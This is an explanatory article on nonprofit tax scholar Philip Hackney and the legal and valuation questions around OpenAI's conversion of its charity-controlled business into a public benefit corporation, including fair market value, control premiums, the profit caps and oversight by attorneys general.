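# Philip Hackney on protecting and valuing OpenAI's charitable assets

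## Hackney, OpenAI's nonprofit and the rule that charitable assets stay charitable

Philip Hackney is an American legal scholar who specialises in the tax law of nonprofits. That field drew unusual attention in 2024, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began to rearrange its ownership. OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity. From 2019 the charity controlled a for-profit subsidiary and had a claim to any profits above a ceiling on investors' returns. OpenAI completed the rearrangement in October 2025, replacing that claim with ordinary shares. An earlier version would also have ended the charity's control of the business.

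Under American law, a charity's money, property and rights are charitable assets, which it must use for charitable purposes. It can transfer them to a for-profit business only in return for their fair market value, the price that a willing and informed buyer and seller would agree on when neither is under pressure. To judge whether OpenAI's nonprofit received fair market value, we need to establish what it owned, value it, examine how its directors reached their decision, and look at earlier cases in which a charity's business was transferred to for-profit owners.

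### Hackney's career and comments

Hackney is a law professor at the University of Pittsburgh. In *Hackney Testimony*, a statement to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Hackney (2023) said he specialises in the federal tax treatment of nonprofits. From 2006 to 2011 he worked in the Office of the Chief Counsel of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), where he oversaw the tax-exempt sector. According to his Pitt Law profile, *Phil Hackney*, he drafted regulations there, advised the commissioner responsible for tax-exempt bodies and litigated cases about them. He had earlier worked on mergers, acquisitions and securities offerings at the law firm Baker Botts in Houston.

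Hackney studies how tax law shapes nonprofits and whether it treats them fairly as channels for political voice. In a 2017 article, he argued that the income tax exemption, as designed, tends to devalue the political voice of labour. He also teaches contracts and is faculty editor of the *Pittsburgh Tax Review*, according to Pitt Law's *Faculty Spotlight*.

Hackney reportedly commented on OpenAI's restructuring in 2024 and 2025, but twelve searches pairing his name with OpenAI's found no article, interview or post with his own words on the subject. The searches did not reach his blogs or the subscription press, where he may well have commented. This section therefore takes its arguments from the law and from other specialists who are on record, several of whom spoke to the Associated Press reporter Thalia Beaty for an early survey of the legal questions.

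### What the nonprofit controlled and what it was owed

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware as OpenAI, Inc., a nonprofit that had to explain its charitable purpose to the IRS to gain tax-exempt status. In *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*, Beaty (2024) compared its September 2016 application for that status with what OpenAI had since become, and found that its plans for its technology and structure had changed significantly. The incorporation papers mentioned funding AI research, development and distribution. Tax filings described a mission of building AI that benefits humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

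The articles of incorporation also state the nonprofit's purpose in words that became central to the dispute. The purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work, "benefits all of humanity", and not to advance "the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) quotes both phrases from the articles. Its signatories were legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees who opposed the restructuring.

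By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded they needed billions of dollars, largely for computing power, and that no existing legal form would let them raise the money while keeping the mission first. OpenAI (2019) announced a hybrid, a partnership called OpenAI LP. Most of the staff, then about 100 people, now worked for the partnership, which continued the research programme the nonprofit had begun. The nonprofit kept some educational and policy programmes and the power to govern the partnership.

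OpenAI called the arrangement "capped-profit". Investors and employees could take profits up to a ceiling negotiated with each of them, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the ceiling was 100 times their investment. If the profits due to someone who had invested $10 million came to $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit the other $2 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, and it predicted that success would generate orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. The nonprofit's claim was therefore worth little if OpenAI did moderately well, but most of the company's value if it did as well as its founders hoped.

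The nonprofit's control came with safeguards. Everyone who invested in or worked for the partnership signed an agreement that its duty to the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, came before their own financial stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. However, OpenAI warned that it might revise the arrangement as the world changed.

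A chart in the law review article *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025) shows the additional companies that later came between the charity and the business. The nonprofit wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, and through it controlled OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company. Control was separate from the economic interests, which belonged mostly to a holding company for the nonprofit, employees and investors, while Microsoft had a minority interest. An investor could therefore be entitled to a large part of the earnings without any power to direct the company.

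Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot* explains that Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's present and future technology but not to AGI, and that its contract also gave the nonprofit's board the power to decide what counted as AGI. The investment papers advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

### Why a charity's gains belong to no one

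A charity may sell what it owns. Suppose a food bank bought land for $200,000 that is now worth $1 million. It may sell the land, even to a developer who wants to build shops there, but the developer must pay the full $1 million, and all of that money, including the $800,000 gain, remains charitable. If the food bank instead sold the land to a director's company for $600,000, $400,000 would pass into private hands, even though the food bank would still exist and have more cash than before.

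In an ordinary business the gain would belong to the shareholders, who could have it paid out to them. A charity has no shareholders, and its directors manage its property without any right to benefit from it. A nonprofit may make a profit but cannot distribute it to owners, a rule that law professor Jens Dammann called the "non-distribution constraint" in an interview for Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*. Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, wrote in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024) that the real owners are taxpayers, who helped to pay for the assets through the charity's tax exemption and donors' deductions. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA School of Law, describes a nonprofit's purpose as a binding commitment to the public.

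Donors do not own the charity either. Once they have made a gift, they generally lose the authority to sue over its use, as Dana Brakman Reiser of Brooklyn Law School argued when Elon Musk, OpenAI's largest early donor, sued OpenAI. That leaves nobody with a personal stake in getting the charity a better price. Most states therefore give the attorney general the task of enforcing a charity's duties on the public's behalf. For OpenAI, that meant the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters.

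The usual term for a transaction of this kind, "conversion", is misleading because, as Jones points out, a charity can only remain a charity or cease to exist. In these transactions, a for-profit company acquires some or all of the charity's assets, and the payment becomes a charitable asset in their place. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, made the same distinction in Fortune (2025), saying that no person or for-profit company could own OpenAI's nonprofit, but that the nonprofit could sell its assets, as nonprofit hospitals have done.

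The first difficulty with OpenAI is identifying the nonprofit's assets. Beaty reported that specialists were asking whether they included patents and other intellectual property, commercial products and licences, and how much giving up control of the for-profit subsidiaries was worth. Some thought OpenAI would have to pay for these things if the nonprofit lost control. Most observers also believed that OpenAI had carefully structured the relations among its entities to try to avoid paying. That structure is hard to accept as a complete answer, because under the 2019 documents the nonprofit held the power to appoint and the claim on profits above the caps, whichever entity held the patents.

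Price is also only one of two legal tests. In *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, Chan Loui and Horwitz argued that a nonprofit must receive fair market value for its assets and may abandon the purposes governing them only in extraordinary circumstances, which they did not see in OpenAI's case. The food bank's land is incidental to feeding people, so money can replace it, but OpenAI's critics argued that control over AGI was the means by which the nonprofit pursued its purpose.

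Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer at Venable who advises nonprofits, took a more permissive view. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI's plans could properly change as long as it reported the changes on its annual tax returns, which it had done. That view allows for new ways of pursuing a purpose, but it does not obviously allow a nonprofit to give up the power to pursue it. A board that wants to change the purpose itself must follow its bylaws and state law, which typically require notice to regulators, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024).

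### The restructuring, 2024 to 2025

The nonprofit's control had already faced a severe test in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days after almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. The CLS Blue Sky Blog observed that many of them had an interest in cashing in on a company then valued at $80 billion to $90 billion.

Investors also pressed OpenAI to restructure. It raised $6.6 billion in the autumn of 2024, on terms that would reportedly turn the investment into debt unless the company changed its structure within two years. In March 2025 it raised another $40 billion, and the lead investor, SoftBank, could cut its $30 billion share by $10 billion if OpenAI had not converted by the end of the year.

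Altman confirmed in autumn 2024 that OpenAI was considering a restructuring. Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, promised that the nonprofit would continue to exist and receive "full value for its current stake". In December, Axios' *OpenAI's chairman wrestles with the company's future* (2024) noted that keeping this promise would probably require the board to put a price on OpenAI's technology.

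OpenAI (2024) published a plan on 27 December to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its rivals Anthropic and xAI had already chosen this form. Unlike a charity, a PBC can distribute profits to shareholders, and Understanding AI doubted that any mechanism existed to make one live up to its public purpose. Under the plan, the PBC would run and control OpenAI's business, while the nonprofit would own a stake in it and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education (Fortune, 2025). The nonprofit would have exchanged control for tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI argued that the company's success would leave the nonprofit better funded and better able to serve the mission.

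Several groups opposed the plan. In February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk bid for the nonprofit's assets, and their lawyer told the two attorneys general that the charity must receive fair compensation for losing control of a transformative technology. Altman replied that OpenAI was not for sale. In April the signatories of the Not For Private Gain letter asked the attorneys general to stop the plan. Other charities also petitioned them, according to Fortune (2025).

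On 5 May 2025 OpenAI agreed to let the nonprofit keep overseeing and controlling the for-profit arm, which would still become a PBC. This greatly weakened Chan Loui and Horwitz's first objection, that the nonprofit would abandon its purpose. The question of price remained because the new company would replace capped returns with ordinary shares.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with both attorneys general, who agreed not to object once OpenAI accepted certain conditions. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the Foundation remains a public charity for tax purposes. Musk's lawsuit over the restructuring failed in 2026 because he brought it too late, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern legal expert on jury ruling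 in OpenAI's favor* (2026). That ruling did not settle whether the terms were fair to the charity.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. It holds 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. All shareholders now gain in proportion to their holdings, with no ceiling. The Foundation therefore shares in the company's growth from the start instead of waiting for investors to reach their caps, but it no longer has a claim to everything above those caps.

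## Pricing control and a claim on future profits

In the restructuring, the nonprofit received shares in exchange for its ordinary interest in the business's profits and its claim to profits above the investors' caps. It also accepted new terms of control. A fair price had to cover everything of value it gave up, but none of these rights had a market price.

The nonprofit's accounts offered little help. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit could be the least of OpenAI’s problems*, reported that the nonprofit's 2023 tax return listed net assets of $21 million, while investors valued the operating company at $157 billion. Accounts usually record property at the price its owner paid and leave out most of the value an organisation creates itself. The food bank's land would still appear at $200,000 after its market price had reached $1 million, and a right to profits that may never arrive can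 appear at zero. Hetzner treated the $21 million as the minimum the for-profit would have to pay, which is its only use as an estimate.

A tax filing from the same period is a better clue. In it, OpenAI stated that it had no "controlled entities" as the tax code defines them, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*. Rose Chan Loui inferred that the nonprofit probably had a right to no more than half of the company's future profits. If the profit share alone decided the price, the ceiling would be half of $157 billion, or $78.5 billion. But the nonprofit's percentage was not fixed, and would have grown with the profits. Transformer found that even valuation experts could not tell whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

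### The claim above the cap

An invented example shows why the range was so wide. Suppose that investors and employees receive the first $100 billion of OpenAI's profits and the nonprofit receives everything after that. Suppose also that there is a 95% chance that OpenAI's lifetime profits will be $50 billion and a 5% chance that they will be $1 trillion. The nonprofit would receive nothing in the first case and $900 billion in the second, so the expected value of its claim is 5% of $900 billion, or $45 billion.

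If the nonprofit exchanged this claim for a plain 25% of all profits, it would receive $12.5 billion in the first case and $250 billion in the second, for an expected value of $24.4 billion. On these assumptions, the exchange would cost the charity nearly half of the claim's expected value.

The result depends heavily on the 5%. If *p* is the probability of the trillion, the claim above the cap is worth 900*p* and the plain share is worth 12.5 + 237.5*p*, both in billions of dollars. The two are equal when *p* is about 1.9%.

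| Chance of $1 trillion in profits | Claim above the cap | 25% of all profits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9.0 billion | $14.9 billion |
| About 1.9% | $17.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| 5% | $45.0 billion | $24.4 billion |
| 10% | $90.0 billion | $36.3 billion |

Nobody can measure whether such a chance is 1% or 5%, because there is no set of similar companies to count. Two appraisers could also agree on the value of the company and disagree completely about the value of the claim on profits above a $100 billion cap. Average profits in the example are $97.5 billion. If OpenAI were certain to earn exactly that amount, the 25% share would still be worth $24.4 billion, but the claim above the cap would be worthless.

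The figures above are also not discounted for time. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar due in 15 years is worth about 24 cents today, so the $45 billion would be worth about $11 billion. The plain share would probably lose less, since part of its value comes from ordinary profits that could arrive sooner.

The real caps were higher than those in the example. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cited an estimate by the columnist Matt Levine that they totaled about $272 billion. With that total, the claim in the example would be worth $36.4 billion, and the break-even probability would rise to about 2.5%. Mowshowitz thought this estimate was too low even when Levine made it, and OpenAI had raised more money since. Each new investor with a capped return added to the amount others could take before the nonprofit received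 its part.

### Whether control needs its own payment

Investors wanted the nonprofit's control to end. Michael Labriola, a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, told Transformer that removing it would make OpenAI significantly more valuable to them. Those who invested in autumn 2024 could reclaim their money with 9% interest if OpenAI missed its two-year deadline for restructuring. But the planned restructuring would also have lifted the profit caps, so this term doesn't show whether investors cared more about the caps or the nonprofit's control.

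Lawyers disagreed about whether the nonprofit had to receive a separate payment for losing control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at the investment firm Hangar Management, saw no legal obligation to pay for control on top of the nonprofit's share of the company's value, although she thought the nonprofit should benefit from the change. Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz believed the law required compensation for everything valuable the nonprofit lost, including control and the company's dedication to charitable purposes.

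Chan Loui and Horwitz's position follows more directly from the definition of fair market value, because an informed seller would not give buyers a power they want without being paid for it. But the payment need not be a separate item, since a larger shareholding could include it. So Blackistone could be right about the form of the payment, and the nonprofit could still have been entitled to the value.

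A control premium is the extra amount a buyer pays, beyond the price of a company's shares, for the power to direct the company. According to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*, it is typically 20% to 30% but can reach 70%. The newsletter applied 20% to 70% to the $300 billion valuation OpenAI was then reportedly seeking, and estimated that control alone was worth $60 billion to $210 billion.

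Adding a premium of this kind to a stake can count the same money twice. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* imagines a company worth $30 billion under awkward nonprofit governance and $100 billion without it, so ending the nonprofit's control adds $70 billion. Suppose the nonprofit has a right to 25% of the profits. Its interest is worth $7.5 billion at the old value and $25 billion at the new one, so the $25 billion already includes $17.5 billion of the gain. An appraiser who added the full $70 billion for control to that $25 billion would count the $17.5 billion twice.

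However, an appraiser who stopped at $25 billion would leave the other $52.5 billion of the gain to shareholders who had no control to sell. The charity's share of the gain is a matter for bargaining, because a buyer who had to hand over all of it would have no reason to buy. Obsolete's range probably involves some double counting, since investors discussing a $300 billion valuation expected the restructuring and would have allowed for it in their price. The caps create a similar overlap, because control is attractive partly for the power to lift them. A buyer who has already paid in full for the profits above the caps should not pay for that power again.

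Some experts doubted that control over OpenAI could have a price. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, told Obsolete that if AGI were five years away, control "could be worth almost infinite amounts of money". Chan Loui told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that the nonprofit's position was "pretty hard to compensate" because it was so rare. Encode, an advocacy group that supported Musk's lawsuit, called control over AGI a "priceless" charitable asset. The signatories of the Not For Private Gain letter also held that no sale price would be adequate, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*.

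These objections lost much of their force in May 2025, when OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. The question then was how much control it was giving up. The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from a special Class N share, and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that it could control the board even after selling its entire 26% stake. An article from The Fletcher School at Tufts University confused ownership with this power when it used the 26% figure to conclude that the nonprofit had lost nearly three-quarters of its control.

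The Foundation did give up some control, though. The company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, but on other matters they may also weigh shareholders' interests. The Midas Project, a group critical of the restructuring, warned that OpenAI might treat pricing, partnerships, release dates and the allocation of computing power as outside safety and security. Under the 2019 arrangement, the duty to the charter came before investors' interests in all of these. The final payment therefore had to cover a partial loss of control as well as the claims on profits.

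### Estimates, a bid and the final stake

The sums that people proposed for the nonprofit between 2024 and 2025 are hard to compare, because they would have paid for different things.

| Date | Amount | What it would pay for | Share of the company's value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $37.5 billion | All the nonprofit's rights, including control | 25% | Obsolete, citing The Information |
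| Late 2024 | At most $78.5 billion | The share of profits only | 50% of $157 billion | Transformer |
| November 2024 | Over $30 billion | Control only | 20% of $157 billion | Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, in Hetzner |
| January 2025 | About $30 billion | All the nonprofit's rights, including control | 19% of $157 billion | Obsolete, citing the Financial Times |
| February 2025 | $97.4 billion | All the nonprofit's assets, including control | 32% of $300 billion | Obsolete |
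| October 2025 | About $130 billion, plus a warrant | The claims on profits and part of the control | 26% of $500 billion | Mowshowitz |

Weissman, whose group Public Citizen campaigns for corporate accountability, meant his 20% to cover only the loss of control. He would have added it to the value of the nonprofit's share of profits. With the ceiling inferred from the tax filing, the total would be about $110 billion, roughly three times what OpenAI was reportedly planning to pay. The law professor Darryll Jones expected OpenAI and Microsoft to be generous because underpaying would invite a lawsuit. He told Hetzner that OpenAI would struggle to "lowball the price" after praising its technology so highly.

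Musk's figure is the only one in the table that came from a would-be buyer. His group offered $97.4 billion in February 2025 and promised to match any higher bid. Obsolete interpreted the offer as covering control of the business and the profits above the caps. On that view, the bid effectively set a minimum price, because the nonprofit's directors would have to explain why they accepted less.

The bid is reasonable evidence that $30 billion was too low for everything the nonprofit had, but it is a less reliable measure of fair market value. Musk owned a competing AI company and was suing OpenAI, so he stood to benefit from making the restructuring slower or more expensive, whether or not the bid succeeded. He was also bidding for complete control, which the nonprofit eventually kept. The final $130 billion is higher than his offer in dollars but is a smaller share of a more valuable company,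 and the nonprofit gave up less for it.

The reported plan of October 2024 is a better comparison. Under that plan, the nonprofit was to receive at least 25% of the company, and a year later it received 26%. The value of the stake more than tripled because the company's valuation rose. Unlike the reported plan, the final terms also let the nonprofit keep the right to appoint the board and gave it a warrant. They were much better than the first terms, whether or not they were fair.

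The warrant restores some of the very large gains the old claim would have brought. It requires the share price to rise tenfold over 15 years, an average of about 17% a year. If OpenAI started at a valuation of $500 billion and issued no new shares, it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. OpenAI called the additional shares "significant", but Mowshowitz noted that it had not disclosed the formula. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much of the old claim the warrant replaces.

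### Whether the Foundation received enough

Mowshowitz argued that the restructuring took more than $250 billion from the nonprofit, and plausibly more than $500 billion. He thought most of the money OpenAI might make would come in scenarios where its profits exceed $1 trillion. Investors would have reached their caps long before then, so by his reasoning the nonprofit held the majority of the future profits and received 26% in return. He objected to these financial terms but was fairly satisfied with the terms on control.

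By Levine's estimate, holders of capped interests could receive at most $272 billion, so those interests cannot be worth more than that today. If OpenAI was worth $500 billion with the caps in place, at least $228 billion of that belonged to the nonprofit, compared with the $130 billion it received. For the nonprofit to have lost $250 billion, Mowshowitz's lower figure, it must have started with $380 billion, or 76% of the company. A loss of $500 billion is impossible at that valuation, which already included the nonprofit's interest, as Mowshowitz acknowledged in a correction. A loss that large would require OpenAI to be worth considerably more than the valuation investors were then paying.

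There are also two reasons to doubt the $228 billion. OpenAI had raised more money since Levine's estimate, which could have increased the total of the caps. More importantly, the $500 billion valuation came from investors who expected the caps to disappear. One of Mowshowitz's readers replied that without the restructuring, the whole company would have been worth less than the nonprofit's 26% stake, since no normal investor would have supported it. If so, much of the $500 billion depended on the exchange, and the nonprofit could not have kept its old share of that value by refusing.

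Mowshowitz rejected this argument about fundraising, saying that OpenAI could have offered uncapped shares to new investors and kept the caps on earlier investments, including Microsoft's. He also thought it implausible that investors who had bought in at a valuation below $200 billion would demand their money back when the company was worth $500 billion. The first point is harder to answer, because a need for new capital explains why future investors should have no cap, but not why earlier investors should be released from theirs without paying for it. The earlier investors might have had the power to block the restructuring, as Microsoft apparently did, but in that case the nonprofit was paying for their consent.

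Mowshowitz's further argument, based on Microsoft's stake, is less convincing. Microsoft held 32.5% before the recent funding rounds and about 27% after the restructuring. Mowshowitz calculated that giving the nonprofit 26% should have reduced Microsoft's stake to 24%, and he suspected that Microsoft had received additional shares at the charity's expense. His calculation works only if the 32.5% excluded the nonprofit's interest. OpenAI described that figure as excluding the recent funding rounds, and dilution from those rounds could explain the fall to 27%.

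The best case for the exchange is that it gave the nonprofit something valuable in the outcomes where its old claim would have paid nothing, which had a 95% chance of happening in the invented example. OpenAI also had a reason to think enormous profits had become less likely. In its May 2025 announcement, quoted in the discussion thread *Can some business person give us a summary on PBCs*, it said the caps had made sense when a single "dominant AGI effort" seemed possible, but did not suit a world with many strong AI companies. Competition tends to reduce profits, and a small fall in the chance of the largest ones would greatly reduce the value of the claim above the caps. However, OpenAI made this argument while investors were paying more and more for its shares.

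The same announcement described the change as "not a sale", but the nonprofit still needed a fair price because it gave up a legal claim and other shareholders gained from the loss of that claim. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the nonprofit exchanges an asset worth $30 billion for 40% of a company that will be worth $100 billion. The nonprofit gains $10 billion and the other shareholders gain $60 billion, so the charity's gain does not show that the price was fair.

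The attorneys general's agreement not to object is some evidence that the price was fair. Delaware's attorney general had reviewed the plan for more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But agreeing not to object is weaker than finding that the price was right, and in California the nonprofit's own board gave the assurance that the terms were fair. The public evidence supports the view that the nonprofit may have given up more than it received, but it does not support any particular figure for the loss.

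### The $167 billion figure

In December 2026 the New York Times obtained the Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. In it, the Foundation valued its interests in OpenAI at about $167 billion on 31 December 2025, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). This made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. It had begun 2025 with about $14 million on hand. Most of the increase came from exchanging rights barely recorded in its accounts for shares with an estimated price.

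The $167 billion total combines $140.2 billion of equity in the company with $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. Only the equity corresponds to the 26% stake, which implies a value of about $539 billion for the whole company. The equity rose by about $10 billion, or 8%, in two months from the $130 billion announced in October 2025. Comparing that figure with the total would exaggerate the growth, because the total includes the additional rights. Slashdot's extract does not identify these rights as the warrant, although the description fits. If they are the warrant, the filing gives the first published estimate of its value, about a sixth of the total.

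The Foundation also cannot readily spend the $167 billion. It gave about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations in 2025, and to spend much more it would need to sell shares, borrow against them or receive dividends. According to The New York Times, the holdings almost certainly gained value during 2026 as OpenAI's valuation rose.

A rise in the value of the shares after the exchange does not show that the exchange was fair, because whatever raised their value may also have raised the value of the rights the nonprofit gave up. In the example's trillion-dollar outcome, the 25% share would bring the charity $250 billion, a record for any charity, but the old claim would have brought it $900 billion. If profits came to only $50 billion, the charity would receive $12.5 billion instead of nothing, and the exchange would look wise in hindsight even if the price had been too low when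 the directors agreed to it.

The food bank could make the same mistake. Suppose it sold its $1 million plot for $600,000 worth of the developer's shares, and the shares then doubled. Its shares would be worth $1.2 million, more than the land was worth when it was sold, but a fair payment in the same shares would have grown to $2 million. The price of the OpenAI nonprofit's rights likewise has to be judged by what informed people could have known in October 2025, including the caps then in force and the range of profits they had reason to expect.

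## Preventing a sale to private investors below fair value

The nonprofit's board had to agree on a price for the nonprofit's rights with a company that the nonprofit controlled. Sam Altman sat on the board and also ran the company. On his podcast, 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin said OpenAI's staff and investors were in direct financial conflict with the company's nonprofit owner. They would own whatever part of the company the nonprofit did not receive, so they would gain from a low price. The public, whom the nonprofit's property was meant to benefit, could not vote to reject a poor offer.

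Giving executives shares can add to the conflict. In autumn 2024 Bret Taylor, the board's chair, told Beaty that the directors had discussed whether to give Altman equity, but not how much. If a company worth $500 billion promised an executive 1% of all the shares that do not go to the charity, raising the charity's stake from 25% to 35% would cost that executive $500 million.

Directors with no shares may also bargain weakly. Rose Chan Loui told Transformer that ideally the charity would hire valuation lawyers to argue with the company's and investors' lawyers until they agreed. She thought this unlikely at OpenAI, because the people who had tried to slow things down had left and the remaining directors were commonly seen as friendly to Altman.

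### Safeguards within the charity

The simplest precaution is to keep directors with a conflict of interest out of the decision. Darryll Jones wrote in Bloomberg Law that a charity must reach fair market value through arm's-length bargaining, in which each party looks after its own interests. He added that it must deal with conflicts when the same people act for both seller and buyer. Excluding conflicted directors also makes the decision easier to defend. The lawyer Andrew Steinberg told Beaty that regulators look mainly at how a board reached its decision, and often defer to its business judgement if no director stands to gain financially.

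This works well when a director owns part of the buyer. If a food bank's director owns the company that wants to buy the food bank's land, the other directors can negotiate the sale alone. It works less well when a director is friends with the chief executive, because a register of financial interests won't show the friendship.

An independent valuation can expose a price that no reasonable assumptions would support, such as the $21 million of net assets in the nonprofit's 2023 accounts. But it can't settle which reasonable assumptions are right. In the earlier example, two honest appraisers could value the claim above the cap at $9 billion and $45 billion. The valuation will also leave out the value of the nonprofit's control if the board asks the appraiser to value only its share of profits.

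### Federal tax rules

Section 4958 of the US tax code taxes insiders who receive more from a charity than they give in return. It covers anyone who had substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years, their close relatives, and businesses in which these people hold more than 35%. If the food bank sold its $1 million plot to a director's company for $600,000, the company would have to repay the $400,000 difference with interest and pay a 25% tax on it, or $100,000. If it did not repay in time, it would owe a further 200% tax, or $800,000.

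The regulation under section 4958 gives boards a reason to follow a fair process. The IRS presumes that a price is fair if directors without conflicts approved it in advance, relied on suitable evidence of value and recorded their reasons at the time. Independent appraisals and offers from open bidding count as evidence. The IRS can rebut the presumption only with evidence that outweighs the board's, and such evidence would be hard to find for rights as difficult to price as OpenAI's.

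Section 4958 would have applied to little of an underpayment to OpenAI's nonprofit, because most of the people who stood to gain were outside investors and ordinary employees, whom it does not normally cover. Directors who knowingly approve an excess benefit owe only 10% of it, up to a combined $20,000 per transaction, however much the charity loses. Aprill concluded that the Foundation is still a public charity. If it were a private foundation, stricter rules would generally bar it from selling property to insiders, even at a fair price.

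Under a separate rule, a charity must serve the public, and any benefit to private parties, including outsiders, must be incidental. If the food bank sold its land for $600,000 to a developer with no connection to its directors, section 4958 would not apply, but the $400,000 discount could break this rule. The IRS's main sanction is to revoke the charity's tax exemption, which would hurt the food bank and let the developer keep the discounted land.

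A charity that disposes of more than 25% of its net assets in a year must also complete Schedule N, an attachment to its annual tax return. It must list the assets, their fair market value and how it determined that value, and disclose whether any of its directors, officers or key employees has become a director, employee or owner of the recipient. A regulator or reporter can use Schedule N to spot a suspicious deal, but the charity supplies the figures itself and usually files them months after the deal has closed. The New York Times obtained the Foundation's 2025 return more than a year after the restructuring.

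### Attorneys general and donors

An attorney general can examine a deal before it closes and go to court to stop it. On 6 December 2024, California deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin wrote to OpenAI asking about its plans to transfer assets and the value of those assets, according to CalMatters (2025). The letter cited OpenAI's articles of incorporation, under which the assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose". Public Citizen pointed out that California's attorney general can also ask a court to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes.

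An attorney general who has these powers may not use them. According to a commentary in ProMarket (2024), attorneys general are notoriously under-resourced, and even one with grave concerns might not accept the cost and political fallout of suing OpenAI's leaders. However, Horwitz, Aprill and Chan Loui (2024) explained in *Legal Complications Await If OpenAI Tries To Shake Off Control* that an attorney general or a court can authorise a third party, such as another charity, to bring a claim.

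Donors usually cannot bring a lawsuit themselves, because a person who sues generally has to show a loss of their own. Luís Calderón Gómez, a tax law specialist at Yeshiva University, told Fortune (2024) that American law is "not very favorable to donors" in this respect. Some donors sign a gift agreement that restricts how the charity may use the money, but Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* warned that such agreements can be difficult to enforce. The Roundtable has promoted a model state law that would let donors go to court. Elon Musk claimed a rarer kind of agreement with Altman, a "founding agreement" over the creation of OpenAI.

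### Whether a fair price is enough

In Jones's account, a sale can work if the charity bargains fairly and receives full value. He told Fortune (2024) that profit and a charitable mission "aren't necessarily mutually exclusive", and that a conflict between them need not be a problem so long as the nonprofit's goal takes precedence.

Chan Loui and Horwitz set a higher standard, under which only extraordinary circumstances justify abandoning a charity's purpose. Besides fair market value, they wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to become independent of the company and to keep its purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. The difference would matter most if the price were very high. Suppose an investor had offered the nonprofit $1 trillion for complete control, and the directors planned to spend the money on hospitals. Chan Loui and Horwitz's standard would rule out the sale because hospitals do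 nothing to make AGI safe, while a test of price and process alone would allow it.

The disagreement is narrower in practice, because Horwitz and colleagues accepted that a board could decide that spinning off the company was the best way to protect the nonprofit's purposes, provided that the nonprofit received adequate compensation. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 decision quoted in the Not For Private Gain (2025) letter, Delaware's supreme court recognised that directors have a special duty to advance a charity's goals and protect its assets, so a board that obtains a fair price has met only part of that duty.

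OpenAI's December 2024 plan would probably have failed Chan Loui and Horwitz's test, because the nonprofit would have lost control of the company and turned to work in fields such as health care and education. The final terms kept the nonprofit's purpose and its power to appoint the company's directors, but did not make the nonprofit independent of the company.

A coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders, including the San Francisco Foundation, petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to act, alleging that OpenAI had allowed charitable assets to be diverted for private profit. In a letter to Bonta on 15 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) replied that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" and denied breaching a "purported charitable trust". It did not answer some of the petition's arguments in detail, saying that many of them would fail under a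 fair account of the facts.

The word "purported" refers to the real legal question of whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. Such a trust arises when someone gives property on terms that oblige the recipient to use it for a charitable purpose, and Musk had to prove that he had done so. Bonta's authority did not depend on those donations, because OpenAI's articles dedicate its assets to charity and California law makes the attorney general responsible for enforcing a charity's articles as well as any trusts. OpenAI's argument was therefore stronger against Musk than against Bonta.

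### The October 2025 agreements

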